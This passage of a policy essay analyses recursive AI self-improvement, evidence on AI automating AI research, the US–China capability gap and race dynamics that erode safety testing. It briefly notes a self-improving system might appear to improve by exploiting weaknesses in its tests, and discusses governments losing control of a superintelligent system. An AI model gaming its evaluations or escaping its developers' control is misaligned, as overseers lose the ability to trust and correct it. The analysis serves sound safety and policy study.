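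The end point also depends on the power law, which is a convenient choice but not the only possible one. Ord considers a case in which each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Growth is then doubly exponential, which is far faster than exponential growth, but it never becomes infinite on any date. (Ord also uses the letter r, for a different quantity. His exponent equals 2 − 1/r in the notation above, so both models change behaviour at 1.)

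Ord's more basic objection is that models of this kind describe an efficiency explosion. Doubling S gives twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, but the worry is mostly about smarter ones. He thinks the efficiency model is something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

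Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to answer this with existing data. The lead author works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. Their model includes capability as well as efficiency, and it doesn't assume that AI does all the research. They ask whether the loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, which requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

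- the returns to research, which is r in the simple model
- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI
- how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms

They estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency grows with how fast research effort grows. By one standard estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year, so efficiency triples. The number of researchers at leading companies and the supply of AI chips have also each roughly tripled every year. Efficiency has grown about as fast as effort, so r is about 1.

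They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Historically, each doubling of training compute has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

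Nobody has measured the figure, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineering at all. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

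In the simple model, a gain of 9% per point means each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it. If r were 1 and the number of people and chips stopped growing, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last. AI progress hasn't slowed like this because the number of people and chips has kept growing very quickly.

I would not put much weight on the gap between 9% and 15%.

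The fourfold figure is based on people's own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But r could be well above 1. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve reach tenfold a year. If that were right and research inputs still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. However, research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

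The 9% is also an average over more than a year of progress, and recent points probably help researchers more than early ones did. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The loop is probably getting stronger but not yet self-sustaining, and the data are too poor to show how close it is.

### Bottlenecks

In the simple model, twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. In practice, researchers also need to run experiments, which use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If experiments limit progress, many of the extra AI researchers would be waiting for chips.

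Suppose that research depends equally on AI labour and experiments, so that doubling the labour alone raises output by about 41%. With a fixed number of chips, r would then have to be above 2 for the loop to accelerate. More efficient software helps by reducing the compute that some experiments need. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so developers still have to run some tests at close to full scale. How well labour can replace experimental compute is probably the most important unknown in the debate, and economists' attempts to estimate it have been inconclusive.

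Training compute could also be a bottleneck. There is evidence that many algorithmic improvements bring large gains only when developers also train bigger models. If so, a country with a fixed number of chips could discover excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them. But researchers may have found improvements of this kind because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips became scarce, they might look for improvements that work at a smaller scale, though nobody knows how many exist.

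Acceleration also depends on the parts of the work that AI doesn't improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the total compute, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. The researchers therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly uses up the improvements it is good at finding, and progress then slows until it learns to find other kinds.

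AI might also improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other work. A feedback loop built on tasks that computers can check easily could transform software and mathematics, while work that is harder to judge, such as diplomacy, changed slowly.

### The time each cycle takes

Even if nothing else ran short, each improved model would take time to develop before it could do research. Ord calls the length of one cycle of improvement the "generation time". This might be seconds for an AI agent that rewrites its own instructions, months for a better training process, and decades for a new method of making chips.

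The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff showed in 1985 that computing speed would become infinite in a finite time if the generation time kept halving. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years. Ord proves that this result depends on the cycles getting shorter without limit. If every cycle takes at least a week, for example, capability can't become infinite by any date, no matter how much each cycle adds.

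He thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, and that it would produce an explosion in stages. At first, growth accelerates as AI gradually takes over from people and each cycle gets shorter. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually it levels off. For example, if each cycle improves AI by 10%, yearly cycles bring growth of 10% a year, while monthly cycles would roughly triple capability every year. If a month is the minimum, growth stops accelerating once it reaches that rate.

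Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model that resembles the spread of a disease. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Similarly, AI self-improvement amplifies itself if each improvement raises research productivity by more than the growing difficulty of further progress lowers it. The ratio of that gain to that loss is the reproduction number. If it is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can at most double every six months, however much money and effort go into the research.

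The reproduction number can also fall as researchers use up the ideas within one general approach to AI. Progress then gets harder, and the loop stops amplifying itself until a breakthrough opens up new ideas. In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, a feedback loop that never amplifies itself still brings ASI forward by about 22 years, while a very strong one shortens the gap between AGI and ASI from 72 years to less than six months. These scenarios aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured their inputs, but they show how much the timing of ASI depends on the strength of the feedback.

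Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, have taken the possibility of an explosion in software alone more seriously than most. Ord discusses work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on AI systems that make their own training faster, which would shorten each cycle of improvement as well as improve the model. Eth and Davidson don't suggest that this could continue indefinitely. In later work with three economists, Davidson modelled a slower loop through the economy, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips. That loop could relieve the shortage of computing power, but only as fast as construction allows.

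These models differ on two points that matter for a government. The first is how much we can learn from measurements taken today. Cunningham and colleagues call tracking their threshold arguably the most important empirical task in the field. Ord thinks such measurements are limited evidence, because whether growth goes to infinity depends on the whole future path of the feedback loop. They can both be right, since a government mostly needs to know whether research will speed up over the next year or two, and measuring current feedback helps with that even if it can't predict where the process ends.

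They also differ on computing power. In Burtsev's basic model, extra chips and staff speed up progress but don't change whether the loop amplifies itself. For Cunningham and colleagues, a shortage of chips can weaken the loop. Burtsev accepts that compute could affect the loop if having more of it shortened the development cycle or let more AI-generated ideas reach the next model. Cunningham and colleagues' more pessimistic view seems closer to how AI companies work, given how much compute experiments use.

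### How much AI research has AI taken over?

Anthropic's 26% is the best-known measure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from start to finish after a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings. The measure also doesn't show how much faster the research is going. If people still do the slowest part, AI could lead a quarter or even half of the work with little effect on when the next model is ready.

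OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. This ratio measures how much OpenAI uses agents rather than what they achieve, because a day an agent spends on a failed experiment counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery.

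Other measures have similar problems. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but a researcher with an AI assistant may write a long program where a short one would do. Self-reports can also be badly wrong. A 2025 METR study found that AI tools had made experienced programmers less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the result is a good reason to run experiments as well as surveys.

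When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with those of its human researchers, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. On benchmarks of AI research, leading models generally optimise programs better than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. In another study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas more highly than human ones. But when researchers had AI attempt four research projects on its own, they found weaknesses in its judgement and execution. AI seems to be much better at improving something with a clear score than at completing a project with a vague goal.

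Outsiders still know very little about this work. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving* (Perrigo, 2026) calls an October report on the companies' efforts "a rare look" at them. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most: how quickly algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research budgets are split between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Companies could publish all of these without revealing how their models work.

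### What AI researchers expect

The interviews by Field and colleagues are the most detailed source on what researchers think. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But many who thought it possible doubted that it would lead to explosive growth, and 16 interviews included technical doubts about such growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to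 automate. Two of them thought AI would easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell which ones were good.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Neither group's confidence is very good evidence by itself. Company researchers have seen the newest systems and watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, but they also have a financial interest in optimism, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics face their own pressures, and one said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

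The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers using terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through workshops on self-improving models or personal recommendations, although they also looked for critics. One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' answers into categories for some of the results. The interviews took place in 2025, before AI agents took over most of the coding at leading companies.

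In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because AI could build its successor without doing it any faster than people do now.

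### The case for doubt

Some sceptics think that nothing fundamentally new is happening. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that researchers have used older models to help write the code for newer ones for years. He said attempts to have AI improve AI systems by itself have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replied that companies are now much closer to those leaps, and that research speeds up as AI does more of it because AI works much faster than people. Thickstun is right that the feedback loop isn't new. But in the models above, a weak loop can become self-sustaining gradually, with no obvious change on the day it happens, so the fact that the loop has been harmless so far isn't very reassuring.

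A better argument for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Defenders of the explosion scenario accept this, since it is already part of r. Continued acceleration then depends on whether AI labour can grow fast enough to make up for it. Better AI adds to the supply of researchers, unlike better products in most industries, so the history of other technologies is a weaker guide here than it first seems.

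The argument from computing power is harder to answer. AI progress has always happened alongside rapid growth in chips, so there is little evidence about what algorithms could achieve without it. Companies may also run out of money or electricity to keep expanding. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A determined government could override some of this opposition, but it couldn't build a chip factory in a month.

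These objections make an endless acceleration unlikely, and they give good reasons to doubt that software alone could produce an explosion soon. They give weaker reasons to expect a manageable pace. In Ord's example, AI research becomes ten times faster than it would be with people alone and then never speeds up again. This wouldn't count as an explosion in any of these models, but it would still produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

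## Could a state that is behind catch up this way?

If a state that is behind runs the same feedback loop as the leader, with equal resources, it will go through the same stages later. It will stay the same number of months behind, but the gap in capability can shrink, hold steady or grow, depending on the returns to research, r.

### A 12-month head start

Suppose that two countries have the same chips and the same method, and one starts its loop 12 months before the other. In the simple model (S = R<sup>r</sup>), if r is below 1 and the loop starts from almost no research, software efficiency grows as

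S ∝ t<sup>r/(1 − r)</sup>

where t is the time since the loop started. With r at 0.5, the exponent is 1 and S grows in a straight line. After the laggard's first 12 months, the leader has been going for 24, so it is 2 times ahead. After the laggard's first 60 months, the leader has been going for 72 and is only 1.2 times ahead. The laggard is still a year behind, but the year hardly matters any more.

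If r is 1, S doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every six months, a leader with a one-year head start stays four times ahead for as long as the loop runs.

If r is 2, S is proportional to 1/(T − t)<sup>2</sup>, where T is the date at which the equation reaches infinity. That infinity isn't realistic, but the approach to it shows what a strong loop does to a lead. Suppose the end point comes at the leader's month 24, and so at month 36 on the same calendar for the laggard:

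| Leader's month | Months to the leader's end point | Months to the laggard's end point | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 4 times |
| 18 | 6 | 18 | 9 times |
| 23 | 1 | 13 | 169 times |

Where self-improvement is strongest, a government that is behind can't catch up through an intelligence explosion by copying the leader's method at the leader's pace, because the more explosive the loop is, the more it favours whoever started first. Ord lists the widening gap between leader and laggard among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, since it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. An eightfold gap between the American and British economies stays eightfold if both grow at the same steady rate, but it keeps widening if growth speeds up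 as an economy gets bigger.

Rough estimates of r are close to 1, which would keep the ratio about constant. If the leader's progress levels off at some limit, the laggard reaches the same limit 12 months later. Whether that is too late depends on what the leader did in those 12 months.

### How far behind is China?

The most common measure of the gap is time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached the same score on its capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. For the best open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and the gap at 8 index points.

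These two numbers for open models are not very consistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year, so 8 points should be worth about seven months. One reason for such mismatches is that capabilities jump when new models are released. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the laggard's model with the nearest frontier model above or below it, or fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models. Each method gives a different lag in months.

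Release dates also understate the American lead in the race to automate research, where internal models matter more than released ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces this figure to Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage means very little. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a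 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small lead, and people's preferences between answers may be a poor measure of whether a model can do research.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the AI gap between the US and China at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. The best models' scores bunch together as they approach a test's maximum, and the gap also depends on which test is used. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, topped a ranking for agentic coding, while Heffernan cites a joint US-UK assessment that found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

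The gap in resources is far larger. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected five large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese ones. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although Chinese government funds make that comparison unreliable.

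A sixteenfold advantage in computing power produces a lead of months because each doubling adds only a few points on the capability index. Sixteenfold is four doublings, which add 18 points at the 4.5 points per doubling that Cunningham and colleagues used. That is about 15 months of progress at the recent rate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, got about 13 months from a similar calculation. The observed lag is around half as long as these estimates, which suggests that Chinese companies are getting outside help or are unusually good at using their chips.

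### More computing power

In the simple model, extra chips make the loop run faster, so a laggard with k times the leader's research compute covers k months of the leader's path every month. If it starts 12 months late, it catches up at the leader's month 12k/(k − 1), whatever the value of r. That is month 24 with twice the leader's compute and month 18 with three times as much. In the r = 2 example, the leader reaches its end point at month 24, so the laggard would need more than twice the leader's compute to catch up before then.

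China is in the opposite position. In this model, a country with half the leader's chips falls half a month further behind every month, and a country with a sixteenth falls nearly a full month further behind. China's real lag hasn't grown like that, because people did most of the research until recently and Chinese companies could learn from American ones. But as AI takes over the research, a country with fewer chips will also have fewer researchers.

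Concentrating a country's chips on research would be of limited help. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading lab that already puts half of its compute into making its AI more capable. A rival that put all of its chips into the same work would devote only twice the leader's share to research, which is far too little to offset a sixteenfold shortage of chips.

US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, are meant to preserve this shortage, but some chips are smuggled in, and Chinese companies rent others from cloud providers abroad. ChinaTalk says the sixteenfold figure already includes rented computing power, and thinks Washington may soon block these rentals. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

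China can also make its own chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 study of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's Ascend chips. But the semiconductor supply chain is spread across many countries, and Forethought argues that no country could recreate all of it alone without losing a massive amount of output in the short term. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites export controls and a crackdown on copying among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

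A country with fewer chips than the leader is at a disadvantage whether or not AI labour can replace experiments. If it can't, self-improvement stalls for lack of research compute, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues, and it stalls first in the country with fewer chips. If it can, the leader can run more AI researchers and is more likely to get an intelligence explosion. The country that is behind is probably better off with the bottleneck, since a leader that has also stalled can't pull far ahead.

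### Copying the leader

A state that is behind can reuse much of what the leader has learned. It can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models, a method known as distillation. It can also steal the leader's model files, read published research, download open models, and hire people who know what works. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these shortcuts. IFP estimates that distillation alone accounts for about 6.5 months of catching up, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments.

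In Gan's model, the follower's speed is

a + δG

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Gan sets δ at about 10.6%, which makes copying responsible for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. It follows from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*: that the follower is about six months behind, and that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader who stopped.

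Under the equation, copying can't put a laggard ahead, because there is less to copy as G shrinks, and when G reaches zero the laggard has only its own research. Stealing a model would bring the laggard level with the leader at once, but it wouldn't provide the leader's chips. A laggard with half the leader's computing power would immediately start to fall behind again, by half a month for every month that passed, and would have to steal again to stay level.

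Copying also takes time, and the leader gains more during that time if the loop is strong. Suppose each advance takes six months to copy. If the leader's efficiency doubles every two years, the leader is only about 19% ahead when the copy is ready. If it doubles every month, the leader is by then 64 times as efficient as the copy. Copying has kept China close at the present rate of progress, but that doesn't show it would do so during an intelligence explosion.

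A state that is behind also cannot count on the leader's models staying easy to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for attempts to harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. However, ChinaTalk points out that resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and that a coding agent's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese company can copy those actions, test the resulting code and train on what works. Coding is an especially useful skill to copy because AI research is mostly software work. Anthropic says that roughly 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the distillation it disclosed in February came from a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax that focused on agentic coding.

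A leader could go further and keep its best research models internal. Forethought thinks the most convincing reason to doubt that one country could outgrow all others is that the others could copy the leader, and that the leader could prevent this only with a large, coordinated government effort. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagrees, because automated research would leave no human employees to leak secrets. That is plausible for a fully automated laboratory, but present laboratories still employ thousands of people.

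Anthropic claims that stopping distillation and evasion of the chip controls could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The low end of that range is about what IFP's calculation would predict. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures.

Published research helps the leader too, since in the simple model it adds to both countries' R. Burtsev compares several networks of researchers using invented but plausible numbers. In an open network, no single group's loop can sustain itself, but the groups improve each other's work enough that the whole network can. The open network gets from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories that share little. A leader that stops publishing may therefore slow itself as well as its rival.

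### A better algorithm

A laggard might find a method that the leader has missed. The model could represent this as a one-off jump in S or, if the method opened up a richer set of ideas, as a higher r. A jump of a given size matters less when the gap is growing quickly. At month 18 in the r = 2 example, a discovery that tripled the laggard's efficiency would still leave it with only a third of the leader's.

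Epoch's Anson Ho, cited by ChinaTalk, argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with fewer chips to find software improvements faster, since those with more chips can run more experiments. Scarcity might push Chinese researchers towards more efficient methods, and DeepSeek's success is the usual example. But American companies can also adopt Chinese discoveries, and they have more chips to use them on.

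Automated research could improve the odds of such a discovery, so the quality of China's systems matters. There is little public evidence about it. The Shanghai Innovation Institute and MiniMax have made claims about the number of new architectures and the amount of AI-written code, but not about better models. According to Chow, Chinese companies and researchers were only "beginning to broach the subject" of self-improving AI in June 2026.

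A Chinese preprint of September 2026 describes five levels of self-improvement, from mostly human-led development to systems that improve the way they improve themselves. The work was motivated partly by the rising cost of computing power, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* The preprint acknowledges that the cost of developing and testing successors could outweigh the benefits, and that a system might appear to improve by exploiting weaknesses in its tests.

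Live Science also describes an experiment with a system called A-Evolve-Training, which it doesn't identify as Chinese. The system tried different training techniques on a language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and used each round's results to plan the next. After four rounds, the model's benchmark scores had improved modestly. This is a feedback loop, but it improved an existing model of moderate size and didn't produce a system better at doing the research.

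A Chinese system could support a catch-up plan only if it beat human researchers given the same chips and time, its improvements still worked at full scale, and the resulting model was better at the next round of research. No public result from China meets all three conditions.

### A leader that slows down

The gap could also close because the leader slows or stops. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This assumes that Chinese projects would keep their speed when they have less to copy.

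Gan shows that if four fifths of the laggard's progress comes from copying, and its own research runs at a constant speed, catching a halted leader takes about twice as long as the original lead. Closing a six-month lead would therefore take about 12 months. A follower that didn't rely on copying and had as much computing power as the leader would close the same gap in 4.4 months, because its research wouldn't slow down as it approached the leader.

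In Gan's main scenario, a leader could also slow to about 13% of its full speed without being overtaken, because that is how fast the follower's own research runs at the same capability. Even if the leader stops for 36 months and the follower passes it, the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its chips have multiplied during the pause and the follower has had nobody to copy since taking the lead. These results assume that Chinese research is weak, which a large programme of AI researchers might change.

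ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. It expects limits on American companies' computing power or automated research to shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. If the companies kept developing models but delayed releasing them, Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from, and the true gap might even widen.

Gan uses the same model to compare measures that slow the follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens the 12-month catch-up time by 1.3 months, while halving the rate of copying lengthens it by 2.9 months. Chip controls do relatively little here because the effect of slower growth takes time to compound, and because the follower depends so heavily on copying. They would matter more over several years, or if AI did most of the research.

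### Fewer safety checks

A state that is behind could try to save time by testing its models less, which shortens each cycle in the simple model. If a cycle takes six months and one of those months is testing, skipping the tests lets the state run cycles 1.2 times as fast. If it has the same resources as the leader but started 12 months later, it would catch up at the leader's month 72, five years after its own start. In the r = 2 example, the leader would have reached its end point four years before that.

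Moving computing power from safety research to capability research gains even less. The leading lab in Gan's model spends 5% of its compute on safety and 50% on capability research. Moving all of the safety compute would give capability research a tenth more, but because the model has diminishing returns, progress would be only about 5% faster. Giving up safety research is therefore a poor way for a state that is a year behind to catch up, though it could decide a race between two states that are weeks apart.

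## Why might states race despite the danger?

A government that speeds up its AI research by testing less accepts a higher risk of losing control of what it builds. It might still do this if it thought winning the race was valuable enough or losing it dangerous enough. How sensible this is depends partly on what the winner would get.

### The prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no country should race, but they first set out the case for racing. It has four assumptions:

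1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A state's security depends on who gets that advantage.
4. At least one rival is racing or probably will.

Most of the disagreement is about the decisive advantage. Large numbers of AGI systems could greatly speed up research and production. A country that gained a large lead in technology and industry this way could build weapons that others couldn't match. If an intelligence explosion made this happen within months, rivals would have little time to respond.

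If AI gave no country a decisive advantage, countries would still compete over it, but none could win for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody talks about a GDP race. A country that fell behind could catch up later, and the other countries together could still resist the leader.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two conditions for ASI to give a state a decisive military advantage. ASI would have to improve military power too suddenly for other states to keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since no state can safely attack a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

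In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in reality. The defender could build decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks, or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Fearon also thinks a perfect missile defence is unachievable. He worries more about AI helping small groups to make weapons of mass destruction.

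Others worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which are hard to destroy mainly because they are hard to find. Rendall and colleagues also cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's warning that an ASI would have powers people have traditionally attributed to gods. On this view, our guesses about whether it could disarm a nuclear state are about as reliable as a gorilla's guesses about how humans might defeat it. This argument is weak, because it would support any claim about ASI equally well. But Fearon seems more convincing about the first years of AGI, when an attacker would still depend on familiar sensors and missiles, than about what an ASI might invent later.

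### How big a lead would it take?

Even if very advanced AI could defeat today's armed forces, it might not defeat a rival with slightly older AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, such as drones, which better software alone doesn't produce.

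Espionage makes a big lead harder to keep. On a common five-level scale of computer security, only level 5 protects against the best-resourced state attackers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025. If security stays that weak, a rival could keep stealing the leader's newest model.

The main reply to both points is that an intelligence explosion could widen the gap faster than a rival could close it with spies and factories. In the earlier example with r at 2, the advantage from a 12-month head start grew from fourfold to 169-fold in 11 months.

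But a faster intelligence explosion would be harder to control. An AI system that could defeat a rival superpower's armed forces could presumably defeat those of the country that built it. A government that lost control of such a system would gain no advantage from it. Katzke and Futerman add that even a well-controlled superintelligence could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect by giving a few officials too much power.

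A decisive advantage therefore needs more to go right than advocates of racing usually admit. But governments may race even if they think such an advantage is unlikely, because they can't tolerate even a small chance that a rival will get it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

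### Racing to be safe

Some people favour racing because they worry about safety. Aschenbrenner wants a merged American project to be able to give up some of its lead to improve safety. He also expects a healthy lead to let the United States negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues find several weak points in this plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want those rules, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. Aschenbrenner is right that a lead could give the United States time for safety work, but a government that has spent years insisting it must win may find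 it hard to stop racing once it is ahead.

Advocates of racing also say that safety researchers learn most from the newest models, so slowing AI progress would slow safety research too. This is partly right, since methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones, and better AI could do some of the safety research itself. But if AI progress goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before more dangerous ones replace them. Many safety tests are also useful mainly because a bad result can stop a release, and a government in a race may go ahead despite a bad result.

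### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of how a race could weaken safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

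In one model of an AI race, a team gets 1 point for building safe AI and 0 for a disaster. If a rival builds safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Each team cuts its safety level until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk.

For two teams with µ at 1.5, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster (the arithmetic is done here for illustration):

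| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about capabilities assumes it has an even chance of winning and stays fairly safe. If all capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1.

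This suggests that good intelligence about a rival's laboratories could make a close race worse. But it could also help, because a leader that discovered it was far ahead could take every precaution, and the 52% is an average over large and small leads. A government also can't choose to know nothing about its own AI, so the safest row isn't really an option. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares the same three states of knowledge in a model that also varies how much a small lead matters.

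The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 collection, comes close to the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when states don't know what their rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. But Kreps fears that states will misjudge each other and end up fighting, while Armstrong and colleagues' model covers only accidents caused by weak safety. Disclosing capabilities could make war less likely and an accident more likely. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, thinks speed itself is the problem, because companies under competitive pressure are already cutting corners.

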